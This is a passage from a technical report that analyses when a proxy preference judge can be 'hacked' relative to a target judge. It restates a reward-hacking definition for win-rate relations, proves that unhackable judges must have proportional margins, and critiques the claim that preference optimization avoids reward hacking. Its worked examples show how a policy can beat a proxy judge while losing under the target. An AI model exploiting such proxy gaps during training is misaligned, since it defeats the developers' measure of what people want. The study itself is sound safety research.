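The two rules nearly coincide for a very noisy judge. When z is close to zero, σ(z) is approximately ½ + z/4, so the win rate is approximately ½ + (J(π) − J(π'))/4. At the other extreme, a judge who never errs responds only to the order of the rewards, so a gap between 0 and 10 counts as much as a gap between 0 and 0.01.

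### A fixed opponent

A developer can avoid cycles by measuring every policy against the same opponent μ. The score is

P(π ≻ μ) = Σ π(y) P(y ≻ μ),

which is an expected return with P(y ≻ μ) as the reward for response y. The ranking is complete and transitive, and every theorem about reward functions applies to it without change. What drops out is any information about how the policy would fare against someone else.

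The choice of μ can reverse the ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, paper scores 1 and scissors scores 0 against an opponent who always plays rock, but paper scores 0 and scissors scores ½ against one who always plays scissors. With the dice, π₁ scores higher than π₃ when the opponent is π₂, but lower than π₂ when the opponent is π₃.

Cyclic preferences are not needed for a reversal. In the Bradley-Terry table, m scores 0.233 against a, while always giving b scores 0.182. Against c, the scores are 0.633 for m and 0.667 for b. In general, the ranking of all policies is the same for every opponent only if the margins are additive. The proof is worked out here for the case where the ranking is not a complete tie:

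1. If every opponent gives the same ranking, the rewards from any two opponents are equivalent. With one prompt, each must therefore have the form kr + m₀ for a common reward r, with k > 0.
2. Apply this to an opponent who always gives y'. Its margins are A(y, y') = k(y')r(y) + m₀(y'), and A(y', y') = 0, so A(y, y') = k(y')(r(y) − r(y')).
3. Swapping the two responses must change the sign of the margin. This forces k(y) = k(y') whenever r(y) ≠ r(y').
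4. Since r takes at least two values, k is the same for every response. (Two responses with equal r share the k of any response whose r differs.) The margins are then additive.

Under Bradley-Terry, the opponent's strength determines which of two policies with the same expected return has the higher win rate. Suppose a steady policy always earns a reward of 0 and an erratic one earns 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both have an expected return of 0. Against an opponent with reward −2, the steady policy wins 88.1% of the time and the erratic one 74.1%. Against an opponent with reward 2, the steady policy wins 11.9% of the time and the erratic one 25.9%. Consistency helps against a weak opponent because a bad response lowers the chance of winning more than an outstanding one raises it, and the reverse is true against a strong opponent.

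The same curve appears in a psychological model of choice from Perepelitsa (2019), *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*. People in the model choose the gamble with the lowest average of 1/(1 + e^u), where u is the utility of the outcome. Under Bradley-Terry, 1/(1 + e^u) is the probability that a response with reward u loses to one with reward 0. Perepelitsa finds that these people avoid risk when facing gains and seek it when facing losses, and notes that adding a constant to u can change which gamble they prefer. For policies, adding a constant to u is equivalent to choosing a weaker or stronger opponent.

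The Borda winner is the response with the best score against an opponent that plays every response equally often. The result still depends on the choice of opponent. Dudík and colleagues point out that adding identical copies of an existing response can change the winner, because the copies shift the opponent toward that response. Oversampling rock changed the fitted rewards in the same way in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example.

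Ranking responses by their total margins can give a different winner when some are removed, even if the responses are genuinely different. Brandl and Brandt describe 100 delegates who vote on four budget proposals. Proposal 1 beats proposal 2 by 40 votes, proposal 2 beats proposal 3 by 10, and proposal 3 beats proposal 1 by 10. Proposals 1 and 3 each beat proposal 4 by 80, while proposal 4 beats proposal 2 by 10. Adding up each proposal's margins puts proposal 1 first with 110 and proposal 3 second with 80. But if proposals 2 and 4 are withdrawn, proposal 3 beats proposal 1 by 10 votes. The minimax winner gives proposals 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and these stay the same if proposal 4 is withdrawn.

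Some training methods use a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues give the example of Identity Preference Optimization, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. They also consider a limiting case of their own method in which the policy trains only against the starting model. They do not expect this version to reach a minimax winner in general, because another policy may beat the one that does best against the starting model. Swamy and colleagues instead score each trajectory by the share of the current policy's other trajectories it beats. Their opponent, and so their reward, changes as the policy improves.

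### The worst opponent

The worst-case score replaces a chosen opponent with the most damaging one:

W(π) = min over y of P(π ≻ y).

As in the test for a minimax winner, one needs to check only single responses as opponents. W assigns each policy a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. Every policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so none can score above ½. The policies that reach ½ are the minimax winners.

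Research on game-based training already uses this measure in another form. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) evaluates a policy by its duality gap, which is the highest win rate any opponent achieves against it minus its own lowest win rate. The first number is 1 − W(π) and the second is W(π), so the gap is 1 − 2W(π), and reducing it is equivalent to raising the worst-case score.

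W is a good guide to how close a policy is to a minimax winner, but a poor way to rank ordinary policies. Suppose the judge has a strict order over responses and always picks the better one. The worst opponent always gives the top response, y₁. A policy ties with it when it also gives y₁ and otherwise loses, so

W(π) = ½π(y₁).

If a judge gives credit only for the top response, a policy that always gives the second-best response scores 0, the same as one that always gives the worst. When responses are long texts, a language model gives any particular one with a tiny probability, so nearly every policy would score close to 0.

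A Bradley-Terry judge is less severe. The top response is still the worst opponent, so W is an expected return with σ(r(y) − r(y₁)) as the reward. This reward rises steeply near the top, so the score favors policies with some chance of a very good response. In the example of m and b, the worst opponent is a, and m scores 0.233 while b scores 0.182. Expected return also ranks m first, but the head-to-head comparison ranks b first.

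When preferences are cyclic, different policies can have different worst opponents, and the worst-case score W need not be an expected return. Rock, paper and scissors each have a W of 0. An expected return would give an even mixture of the three their average, which is also 0, but the mixture's W is ½. A mixture's W is never lower than the average of its policies' scores, and it can be much higher.

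### Dominance

Under dominance, π ranks above π' if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The order is transitive and requires no assumption about which opponent matters, but it allows no trade-offs. If π does one percentage point worse than π' against a single opponent, it does not rank above π', even if it does fifty points better against every other. Since m does better than b against a but worse against b and c, neither policy dominates the other.

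A judge with consistent preferences still produces many rankings. A policy π has first-order stochastic dominance over π' if, for every k, it gives the top k responses at least as much total probability as π' does, and strictly more for some k. Under a Bradley-Terry model in which all responses have different rewards, a better response has a higher win rate against every opponent. So if π has first-order stochastic dominance over π', it also ranks above π' in the dominance order.

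In rock-paper-scissors, no two policies are comparable. To see this, let d be the difference π − π' for each move. The changes in score are then:

- against rock, ½(d(paper) − d(scissors));
- against paper, ½(d(scissors) − d(rock));
- against scissors, ½(d(rock) − d(paper)).

These add up to zero, so if none is negative, all three are zero and d is the same for every move. The entries of d also add up to zero, because each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so d is zero and the policies are identical.

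A more general result, also derived here, is that no policy dominates another if some minimax winner μ gives every response positive probability. Such a μ has a margin of at least zero against each response. Its average margin against itself is zero, and that average gives weight to every response, so each margin must be zero. Every policy therefore wins exactly half the time against μ. If π dominated π', it would do better than π' against some response and worse against none, so it would also do better than π' against μ, which is impossible.

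When dominance ranks two policies, the other formulas never contradict it. If π dominates π', then π scores at least as high as π' against every fixed opponent and in the worst case. Because π' is one of those opponents and scores one half against itself, π wins at least half the time head to head. The two policies can still tie in that contest. For example, if a ties with b but beats c more often than b does, always giving a can dominate always giving b.

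### Judging whole policies

A person could also read a batch of outputs from each policy and say which policy they would rather have. This replaces the matrix over responses with a function D(π, π'), the probability that the person prefers π to π'. D need not equal the average over pairs of responses. Its ranking is complete if the person must always pick a policy or declare a tie, and whether it is transitive depends on the person.

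A judgement between whole policies can reflect features that no single pair of responses contains. A policy that writes the same excellent poem for everyone may win most comparisons against one that writes varied poems, but a publisher might prefer the second. Or suppose a policy gives dangerous advice once in a thousand responses and loses all of those comparisons, but wins 60% of the rest. Its win rate is still 59.9%, but a person who knew about the dangerous advice might reject the policy outright.

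A person who compares two policies directly can take a rare response into account only if they know about it. A response that occurs one time in a thousand has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a batch of 100 outputs. Direct judgement is also expensive, and without further assumptions, we can't infer anything about one pair of policies from a judgement of another.

An example from Brandl and Brandt shows how irregular such judgements could be. Suppose there are two responses, a and b, and someone prefers one policy to another only if the first gives a with probability above 2/3 and the second gives it with probability below 1/3. They prefer a policy that gives a 90% of the time to one that gives it 10% of the time, but see no difference between 90% and 50%, or between 50% and 10%. This plausibly describes someone who notices only large differences. No win-rate relation can produce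 these preferences, because with two responses, a win-rate relation that favors a at all must favor every increase in the probability of a.

### Fishburn's theory of preferences without transitivity

Economists usually represent preferences over gambles by expected utility, the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. A gamble assigns probabilities to outcomes, just as a policy assigns probabilities to responses, and expected utility plays the part of expected return. In 1982, Fishburn proposed a more general theory in *Nontransitive measurable utility*. In place of a number for each gamble, it uses a function φ of two gambles and says that

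π is preferred to π' if and only if φ(π, π') > 0.

The function φ must be skew-symmetric, meaning φ(π, π') = −φ(π', π), and bilinear, meaning linear in each gamble when the other stays fixed. It is therefore called a skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. According to Fishburn, Germain Kreweras first described this form in 1961.

The margin πᵀAπ' has both properties, so every win-rate relation is an SSB preference. The converse also holds with finitely many responses. Bilinearity means that φ is fixed by its values on pairs of single responses, and one can shrink those values until they all lie between −½ and ½. They then form a margin matrix with the same preferences over policies. Fishburn's axioms therefore describe exactly the comparisons of policies that a win rate can produce. As Brandl and Brandt report them, the axioms are:

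- **Continuity.** If π₁ is preferred to π₂ and π₂ to π₃, some mixture of π₁ and π₃ ties with π₂.
- **Dominance.** If π₁ is preferred to π₂ and is at least as good as π₃, it is preferred to every mixture that gives both some weight. The same holds with the preferences reversed, and a policy that ties with both ties with every mixture of them.
- **Symmetry.** Suppose π₂ ties with an even mixture of π₁ and π₃, and λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₃ ties with an even mixture of π₁ and π₂. Then λπ₃ + (1 − λ)π₁ ties with an even mixture of π₃ and π₂.

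The second axiom, also called dominance, concerns how one policy compares with a mixture of two others, and is unrelated to the dominance order. It holds for win rates because a policy's win rate against a mixture is a weighted average of its win rates against the two policies in it.

Symmetry is harder to interpret. It ensures that the strength of preference for π₁ over π₂ is the negative of the strength of preference for π₂ over π₁. Fishburn was "a bit uncertain" whether to treat it as a convention or as something experiments could test. His version applies only to policies ranked in order from π₁ to π₃. Brandl and Brandt show that one can weaken the second axiom if one strengthens the other two.

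The axioms also fix φ up to a positive multiple. The winners of all contests between policies determine the ratio of any two margins, even though the winner of a single contest doesn't determine the size of its margin. Two preference functions therefore give the same win-rate relation only if one margin matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

The theory drops two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirements, transitivity and independence. Independence requires that if π is preferred to π', it stays preferred after each is mixed in the same proportion with a third policy. The Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in how people choose between gambles, violates independence.

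Win rates can violate independence even under Bradley-Terry. Always giving b beats m, which gives a with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3. But if each policy is mixed half and half with always giving a, the order reverses. The first becomes an even mixture of a and b, the second gives a with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3, and the first now wins only 48.8% of the time. Expected return can't reverse in this way, because the mixing halves the difference between the two policies' returns without changing its sign.

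### When the win-rate relation is transitive

In *Transitive measurable utility*, Fishburn (1983) studied the case where transitivity holds. Brandl and Brandt describe the resulting preferences as weighted linear utility, a form due to Chew Soo Hong. Each policy has an average utility u(π) and a positive average weight w(π), and policies are ranked by the ratio u(π)/w(π). The margin between two policies π and π' is proportional to u(π)w(π') − u(π')w(π). If independence also holds, the weight is constant, so the ratio becomes an ordinary expected utility and the margins take the additive form.

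With three responses and no cycle among them, the win-rate relation always has this ratio form. Suppose a beats b by a margin of x, b beats c by y, and a beats c by z, all positive. Define

V(π) = (zπ(a) + yπ(b)) / (π(a) + ((x + y)/z)π(b) + π(c)).

Cross-multiplying the inequality V(π) > V(π') and canceling terms leaves πᵀAπ' > 0. V therefore ranks policies in the same order as their head-to-head contests, so the ranking is transitive. In the Bradley-Terry table, the policy that always gives b has V = 0.1375 and m has V = 0.1333, which matches b's narrow win. If x + y = z, V's denominator is 1 for every policy and V is an expected return.

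This report's proof does not extend to four responses, since the cycle with rewards 15, 10, 5 and 0 is a counterexample. So with a Bradley-Terry judge and a single prompt, a cycle among policies requires at least four responses with different rewards.

### The case for the win rate, and its price

The preference relation used to define hackability can be intransitive. Fishburn argued that reasonable people sometimes hold cyclic preferences that reflect what they truly feel, and that decision theorists were too averse to them. Brandl and Brandt add a more practical argument. If every mixture of the available options is also available, continuity and convexity (the requirement that mixing preserves preferences) are enough to guarantee a best choice. These choices are also consistent, because removing an option that was not chosen never changes the decision. Hackability requires even less, since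 it compares only two policies at a time.

Brandl and Brandt also show why the win rate is a natural way to combine many people's preferences. They require a rule to treat everyone alike, respect unanimous preferences, and, when comparing mixtures of some responses, depend only on how people rank those mixtures. With at least five responses and a wide enough range of possible individual preferences, the win-rate relation is the only rule that qualifies. It draws one response from each policy, picks a person at random, and ranks one policy above another if that person is more likely to prefer its response.

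Brandl and Brandt prove that a rule of this kind can exist only if every person prefers whichever policy is more likely to give the response they like better, regardless of how much more they like it. Some experiments with people choosing between gambles support this assumption, but it excludes anyone who would accept slightly worse responses most of the time to avoid a catastrophic one in a thousand.

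Among the five rules, the win-rate relation is the best replacement for expected return when only a preference function is available. It requires no choice of opponent, can compare any two policies, and distinguishes between policies that are far from the best. It also reduces to expected return when the margins are additive. A fixed-opponent score is easier to work with, but it turns the problem back into one about rewards, which then depend on the developer's choice of opponent.

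## Hackability restated for two preference functions over all stochastic policies

Skalse and colleagues' definition asks whether two rankings ever put a pair of policies in opposite orders. The win-rate relation can compare any two policies, so the definition carries over almost word for word. A proxy preference function P̃ and a target P are hackable, relative to a policy set Π, if Π contains policies π and π' with

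P̃(π ≻ π') > ½ and P(π ≻ π') < ½.

In terms of margins, this means πᵀÃπ' > 0 and πᵀAπ' < 0. If Π contains no such policies, the pair of preference functions is unhackable. A preference function is trivial on Π if every contest between policies in Π is a tie, and two preference functions are equivalent if every such contest has the same result under both. No published restatement of this kind seems to exist, so the results below are derived here unless a source is named.

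The definition remains well-defined when preferences contain cycles, because it applies to one pair of policies at a time and no third policy affects which of the two is preferred. Like the original, it is also symmetric in the proxy and target, because if π beats π' under the proxy and loses to it under the target, then π' beats π under the target and loses to it under the proxy.

When every margin is a difference in reward, πᵀAπ' is a positive multiple of J(π) − J(π'), and the restated definition becomes the 2022 one. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) calls such preferences separable and notes that they reduce to ordinary expected utility. Bradley-Terry margins are not separable, and for them the two definitions can give different results. In an earlier example, a safe policy beat a risky one, but dividing every reward by ten reversed the result.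 The two reward functions are equivalent and therefore unhackable under the 2022 definition, but the two judges built from them are hackable under the restated one.

### Two judges who agree on every pair of responses

Suppose the proxy and the target both rank a above b and b above c. The proxy prefers a to b with probability 0.9, the target does so with probability 0.6, and both prefer b to c with probability 0.6. Let one policy give a 30% of the time and c 70% of the time, and let the other always give b. The mixture's win rate is

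- 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55 under the proxy;
- 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46 under the target.

A mixture of a and c beats b under the proxy when the probability of a exceeds 20%, but under the target that probability must exceed 50%. Any probability between these two thresholds gives a hackable pair, because moving from b to the mixture is then an improvement under the proxy and a loss under the target. The proxy exaggerates how much better a is than b, so it ranks the mixture above b even when c is too likely for the target to do so.

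The proxy and target must also have the same margin between a and c, although that margin doesn't affect this example. Suppose instead that both prefer a to b and b to c with probability 0.6, but the proxy prefers a to c with probability 0.9 and the target with probability 0.6. Compare a policy that gives a 75% of the time and c 25% of the time with one that gives a and b equally often. The first policy wins 51.25% of the time under the target and 47.5% under the proxy.

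### The proportional-margins theorem

These examples suggest that the proxy must reproduce the relative sizes of all the target's margins. That is the case.

**Theorem.** Let the policy set contain every probability distribution over a finite set of responses. If two non-trivial preference functions are unhackable on this set, then Ã = cA for some number c > 0.

1. Fix an opponent π' that gives every response positive probability. The margins πᵀAπ' and πᵀÃπ' are both linear in π, and both are zero at π = π'.
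2. From π' one can move a little in any direction that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Suppose neither margin is zero for every π, and neither is a positive multiple of the other. Then some direction makes the proxy margin positive and the target margin negative, and a small step that way gives a policy that beats π' under the proxy and loses to it under the target. Unhackable functions must therefore satisfy Ãπ' = c(π')Aπ', where c(π') is positive but may so far depend on the opponent. No constant can be added, because both margins vanish at π'.
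3. Step 2 excludes opponents for which Aπ' or Ãπ' is zero. Neither matrix is zero, so these opponents fill only slices of lower dimension, like lines drawn on a sheet of paper, and the proof can leave them out.
4. Take two of the remaining opponents, μ and ν, for which Aμ and Aν point along different lines. Applying step 2 to their even mixture gives c'(Aμ + Aν) = c(μ)Aμ + c(ν)Aν, which is possible only if c(μ) = c' = c(ν). If Aμ and Aν lie on the same line, compare each with a third opponent whose vector lies off it.
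5. Such a third opponent exists because A has rank at least two. If A(y, y') is not zero, the column for y has a zero in row y and a nonzero entry in row y', and the column for y' has the reverse, so neither column is a multiple of the other.
6. So c is the same for all the remaining opponents. There are enough of them to determine a matrix completely, and therefore Ã = cA.

Conversely, if Ã = cA with c > 0, every contest has the same winner under both functions. Non-trivial preference functions are therefore unhackable only if they are equivalent, as in the 2022 theorem for rewards. The mixing argument for rewards relied on a scale from the worst policy to the best, which cyclic preferences do not provide. The new proof instead uses small changes around one opponent at a time and does not assume transitivity.

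Because the changes can be arbitrarily small, the theorem holds on any policy set that contains an open set of distributions. Keeping a policy close to a starting model does not prevent hackability if that model gives every response some probability. Restricting attention to good policies, such as those whose worst-case score is within some ε of ½, does not prevent it either. The proof also shows that, unless the proxy's margins are a positive multiple of the target's, almost every policy has a slightly different policy nearby that beats it under the proxy and loses to it under the target.

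With only two responses there is a single margin, so two non-trivial preference functions either agree on every comparison between policies or disagree on every one. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 margins, and the ratios between them must be the same for both functions. For ten responses, that is 44 conditions. Two reward functions over the same ten responses have to satisfy only 8, because a reward function has nine independent differences and its overall scale is free.

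### Which differences between judges matter

A proxy can differ from the target without changing which of any two responses wins most of the time. The theorem identifies which differences are harmless.

| The proxy | Its margins | Hackable with the target? |
|---|---|---|
| reverses each verdict at random with a fixed probability ε below ½ | all shrink by the factor 1 − 2ε | no |
| is a Bradley-Terry judge with half the target's rewards | small margins nearly halve, large ones hardly change | yes, with three or more different rewards |
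| always reports the majority's verdict | every nonzero margin becomes ½ or −½ | yes, unless all nonzero margins have the same size |
| declares a tie when the majority is small | small margins become 0 | yes, if some margins vanish and others remain |

Labeling errors are harmless by this standard if they are equally likely for every pair of responses. But if labelers make more mistakes on long answers than on short ones, the margins shrink by different factors and the theorem applies.

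The third row describes a developer who treats a language model's most likely verdict as the judgement of a crowd. Suppose the crowd prefers a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.6. A mixture of 30% a and 70% c beats b 55% of the time with the crowd, but only 30% of the time with a judge who always reports the majority view. This proxy is therefore hackable even though it is right about every pair of responses.

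The last row shows that a coarser version of the target cannot serve as a safe proxy. A simplification is always unhackable with its target, but by the theorem every non-trivial unhackable proxy is equivalent to the target, so it cannot add ties. Over all stochastic policies, therefore, no win-rate relation has a non-trivial simplification that is also a win-rate relation.

Fishburn's uniqueness result already implies half of the theorem, that two preference functions with identical win-rate relations have proportional margins. The theorem reaches the same conclusion assuming only that the proxy is unhackable, which is a weaker assumption because such a proxy might in principle break the target's ties or add new ones. Brandl and Brandt scale each utility function of this kind, other than complete indifference, so that its largest value is 1. Hackability can be tested directly with the same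 scaling, by dividing each margin matrix by its largest entry and checking whether the results are identical.

### Several prompts

With several prompts, the win margin between two policies is an average over prompts. Each prompt x has its own margin matrix Aₓ, and a policy has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt. Non-trivial preference functions are unhackable only if a single constant c satisfies Ãₓ = cAₓ for every prompt x.

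The proof fixes an opponent as before. Since a change of policy can change the responses to several prompts at once, steps 1 and 2 give a single positive factor for all prompts with that opponent. Step 4, applied at any prompt where the target is not indifferent between all responses, shows that this factor is the same for every opponent. If the target is indifferent between all responses to a prompt, the proxy must be too.

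A proxy can therefore be unhackable on each prompt separately and still be hackable overall. Suppose two prompts are equally common and each has a good and a bad response. The target prefers the good response with probability 0.6 on prompt 1 and 0.7 on prompt 2, while the proxy does so with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7. Let policy A give the good response only on prompt 1, and policy B only on prompt 2. A beats B 60% of the time under the proxy but only 45% of the time under the target. The rankings differ because the proxy overstates the preference on prompt 1, which then outweighs the preference on prompt 2.

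The same problem can arise with a perfect judge if training and deployment use different mixes of prompts. Suppose the judge prefers the good response with probability 0.9 on both prompts, and prompt 1 makes up 60% of the prompts in training but 40% in deployment. Then the first policy wins 58% of the time in training and 42% in deployment. The frequency of each prompt multiplies its margins, so changing the frequencies has the same kind of effect as changing the judge.

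### When the target is a panel

If the target is a group of people, one could place a weaker requirement on the proxy, such as being indifferent whenever every member is. For expected-utility preferences, John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows that even this requires the proxy to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Brandl and Brandt report that Fishburn and William Gehrlein found in 1987 that this result fails for the more general utilities that allow cycles, even under a stronger requirement. A pairwise proxy can therefore match the members' preferences wherever they all agree without being a weighted average of their margins.

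Brandl and Brandt recover the weighted sum by studying the rule that turns members' preferences into a group preference, rather than a single group. They also require that the group's preferences among mixtures of a given set of responses depend only on the members' preferences among those mixtures. This condition is hard to check in practice, because a proxy trained once, on one panel, gives no evidence about what proxy another panel would produce.

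### The same example under the other scores

The earlier example leaves open how often each judge prefers a to c. If both judges follow Bradley-Terry, the odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so the proxy prefers a to c with probability 0.931 and the target with probability 0.692. The table shows how the mixture (30% a, 70% c) and the policy of always giving b score against each single response.

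| Opponent | Proxy: mixture | Proxy: b | Target: mixture | Target: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.198 | 0.100 | 0.365 | 0.400 |
| b | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| c | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.558 | 0.600 |

Against every opponent, the mixture does better than b under the proxy and worse under the target. This pair of judges is therefore hackable whether we replace expected return with the win rate, comparison with a fixed opponent, the worst case or dominance. The general results vary more across these formulas.

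When the opponent μ is fixed, a policy's score against it is an expected return, so the 2022 theorem applies unchanged. If both preference functions use the same μ and neither score is trivial, they are unhackable only if Ãμ = cAμ with c > 0. This is step 2 of the proof above applied to a single opponent. The proxy therefore has to meet a much weaker condition, but the guarantee covers only contests with μ.

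The guarantee is meaningless for some opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, every policy wins equally often against an opponent who plays the three moves with equal probability, so the target score is trivial and every proxy is unhackable with respect to it.

A single judge can also produce a hackable pair if the opponent changes between training and evaluation. Under the Bradley-Terry judge introduced at the start, switching from always giving b to the policy m defined earlier raises the score against a but lowers it against c. A developer who trains against one model and reports win rates against another faces this risk even if the judge is perfect.

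The 2022 theorem does not cover the worst-case score W, because W is not linear, but the same conclusion holds. Two non-trivial worst-case scores are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The proof relies on W being continuous and concave, where concave means that a mixture never scores below the average of its parts.

1. W is not flat on any open set of policies unless A is zero. A concave function that is flat on an open set has its maximum there, so every policy in the set would be a minimax winner. Those that give every response positive probability would tie with every response, and an open set of such policies forces A to be zero.
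2. Suppose the target ties π and π' but the proxy ranks π higher. If their target score is below ½, move π' slightly toward a minimax winner of the target, which raises its target score. If it is exactly ½, move π slightly to a policy with a lower target score, which exists by step 1. In both cases the target now ranks π' higher, and for a small enough move the proxy still ranks π higher. The pair is hackable.
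3. The same argument works with the judges exchanged. Unhackable scores therefore have the same ties, and since they never reverse a strict ranking, they are equivalent.

Equivalence is much easier to achieve under the worst-case score W than under the win-rate relation. For a judge with a strict order who never errs, W(π) is half the probability that π assigns to the top response. Two such judges with the same favorite therefore give every policy the same worst-case score, even if they rank all the other responses in opposite orders. The proxy is then unhackable mainly because almost none of its ranking errors affect the score.

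Under the dominance rule, hacking requires π to dominate π' under the proxy and π' to dominate π under the target. If either judge has a minimax winner that gives every response positive probability, no policy dominates another under that judge, so the pair is unhackable. A rock-paper-scissors target is therefore unhackable with every proxy, even one that reverses all its preferences, so being unhackable under this rule does not show that a proxy is good.

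Where dominance does rank policies, Gordan's theorem on systems of linear inequalities gives a sufficient condition for hacking. If no score is trivial, and no proxy score against any opponent ranks all policies the same way as a target score against any opponent, then some change of policy helps against every opponent under the proxy and hurts against every opponent under the target. In the table, the gap between a and b is at least 3.3 times the gap between b and c in all proxy scores, and at most 1.1 times in all target scores. No proxy score can therefore rank all policies the same way as a target score, so such a change must exist.

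The theorem need not hold when a person compares whole policies directly. In Brandl and Brandt's two-response example, a person prefers one policy to another only if the first usually gives a and the second rarely does. Suppose the target prefers whichever policy gives a more often. The two preferences never strictly rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, yet they are neither trivial nor equivalent. The person's preference is a simplification of the target on the set of all stochastic policies, which no win-rate relation could be.

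Brandl and Brandt use the example to show what continuity and convexity still allow without Fishburn's symmetry axiom. It also shows why the theorem needs linearity. A judge who ignores small differences between responses is hackable, because those differences add up across a policy. If the judge instead compares whole policies and ignores only small differences between them, the judgment takes the total difference into account.

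### Does optimizing preferences directly avoid reward hacking?

Munos and colleagues suggest that optimizing preferences directly, without learning a reward, has "the potential to avoid reward hacking". They say this in passing while reviewing earlier work, and offer no proof. Under the restated definition, a learned preference model is also a proxy. It is hackable unless its errors amount to multiplying every margin by the same positive number, and there is no reason to expect a trained network's errors to take that form.

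The suggestion is right about one source of hacking. Suppose the target is a crowd's win-rate relation whose margins are not reward differences, for instance because they form a cycle. Training a policy for expected return uses separable margins, which cannot be proportional to the target's. Every non-trivial reward function is therefore hackable with this target, however much data the developers collect. A preference model can match the target, at least in principle.

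Munos and colleagues also point out that if a preference model has unlimited data and can represent any preference function, it does not depend on which responses the developers sampled. Such a model reproduces the crowd's probabilities on every pair the data cover, so c = 1 and the proxy is unhackable among policies that use only those responses. They add that approximate models and limited data bring some of the dependence back.

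The advantage disappears if the target is expected return. In that case, even a Bradley-Terry preference model with exactly the right rewards is a hackable proxy whenever three responses have different rewards. The policies m and b show this, since m has the higher return but b wins head to head. Munos and colleagues use that example to argue that maximizing reward can fail to maximize preference, but it is an equally good objection to maximizing preference. Which method avoids the mismatch depends on whether developers care about how often people prefer the result or how good it is on average.

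Their training objective penalizes moving away from the starting model by τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and this penalty can make even a perfect judge hackable under the strict definition. Suppose the judge prefers a to b with probability 0.9, the starting model gives each half the time, and τ is 0.2. A policy that gives a 99% of the time beats one that gives it 90% of the time, with a win rate of 53.6%. Its extra penalty is 5.4 percentage points, more than its 3.6-point margin above 50%, so the penalized comparison favors the 90% policy. Few people would call this reward hacking, but the definition is symmetric, so it counts a cautious choice the same way as a harmful one.

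The experiments in the same paper don't settle the matter. Munos and colleagues say they were meant to show how the method can be implemented, not that it is superior. They trained 13 summarization models in different ways and used PaLM 2 Large, a separate language model, to compare them. In these comparisons, the model trained only to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the 13. The model trained against copies of itself beat the starting model 98.3% of the time, and the one trained on a conventional reward did so 99.0% of the time.

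This pattern could come from a model that had learned to exploit the training judge or from one that had simply learned less. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all their preference-based methods instead of tuning each one. Telling the two explanations apart would require the training judge's verdicts on the same pairs of models, because a hackable pair shows up only where the two judges pick different winners.

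### Stationary policies in sequential problems

In a sequential task, a response is a whole trajectory, and a policy controls the actions but not the environment. The theorem still holds if policies may depend on everything that has happened so far, because such policies can reproduce any mixture of two policies, and the proof needs only a set of policies closed under mixing. It then implies that the two preference functions give proportional win margins across all pairs of available policies. They may still differ about trajectories in ways that no comparison between available policies can reveal.

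Stationary policies are not closed under mixing. Using visit counts solves this problem for rewards, and also for a judge that compares single steps. Suppose the judge draws one step at random from each trajectory, with earlier steps more likely, and compares the two state-action pairs. The win margin is then linear in each policy's visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that the visit counts of stationary policies with positive action probabilities form the interior of a convex region. The proof above therefore applies, with visit counts in place of response probabilities.

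For judges that look at whole trajectories, the theorem is false in general. Here is a counterexample. An agent has one state and two actions, a and b, and the judges look only at its first three actions. A stationary policy is then a single number p, the probability of a at every step. The target prefers trajectories with more a's, by a margin of 1/6 for each extra a. The proxy also counts the a's but has these preferences:

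- one a beats none by a margin of 1/3;
- one a beats two by a margin of 2/9;
- three a's beat two by a margin of 1/3;
- all other pairs tie.

Adding up the possible outcomes gives the margin by which a policy with probability p beats one with probability q. Under the target it is (p − q)/2. Under the proxy it is

(p − q)(p + q − 1)².

The squared factor is never negative, so the proxy never reverses the target's ranking. It adds ties, because the margin is zero whenever p + q = 1. For example, a policy that chooses action a 80% of the time ties with one that chooses it 20% of the time. The pair is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent on the set of all stationary policies, which contains an open set. The counterexample still holds with more actions, because the proxy and target can both treat every action other than a alike.

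Only the restriction to stationary policies prevents hacking here. An agent that remembers its earlier actions can choose a exactly twice or exactly once. The target prefers the two-a plan, but the proxy prefers the one-a plan with probability 13/18. Stationary policies cannot isolate that disagreement, because any change in p shifts the probabilities of zero, one, two and three a's together.

The theorem has not been proved for more natural judges of whole trajectories. The most important case is a Bradley-Terry judge that compares total rewards, as in the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Part of the argument in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* still works. If the judges use only a bounded number of steps, win margins are polynomials in the action probabilities. So if the gradients of the two margins against some opponent are nonzero and point in different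 directions at that opponent, a small change of policy produces a hackable pair.

The converse is harder to establish. For rewards, the step from matching gradients to equivalence relied on linearity in visit counts, which comparisons of whole trajectories generally lack. Also, comparing policies with a fixed opponent shows only which ones beat it, tie with it or lose to it, whereas a reward ranks all the policies against one another.

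This gap does not arise for language models if the state is the entire text so far. A stationary policy then depends on the full history and can produce any distribution over responses up to a fixed length. However, a real network cannot produce all of those distributions, which is the same obstacle described earlier for the 2022 theorem.

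## Finite policy sets: ties, cycles and proxies that cannot be hacked

Over all stochastic policies, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if its margins are a positive multiple of the target's. The proof relies on small changes of policy, which aren't possible in a finite set, such as a dozen saved versions of a model from which a developer picks one. For rewards on a finite set, Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper guarantees an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the target, unless the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. Preference functions usually have many more such proxies. This report derives the results and proofs below, except where it cites a source.

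### Counting the free margins

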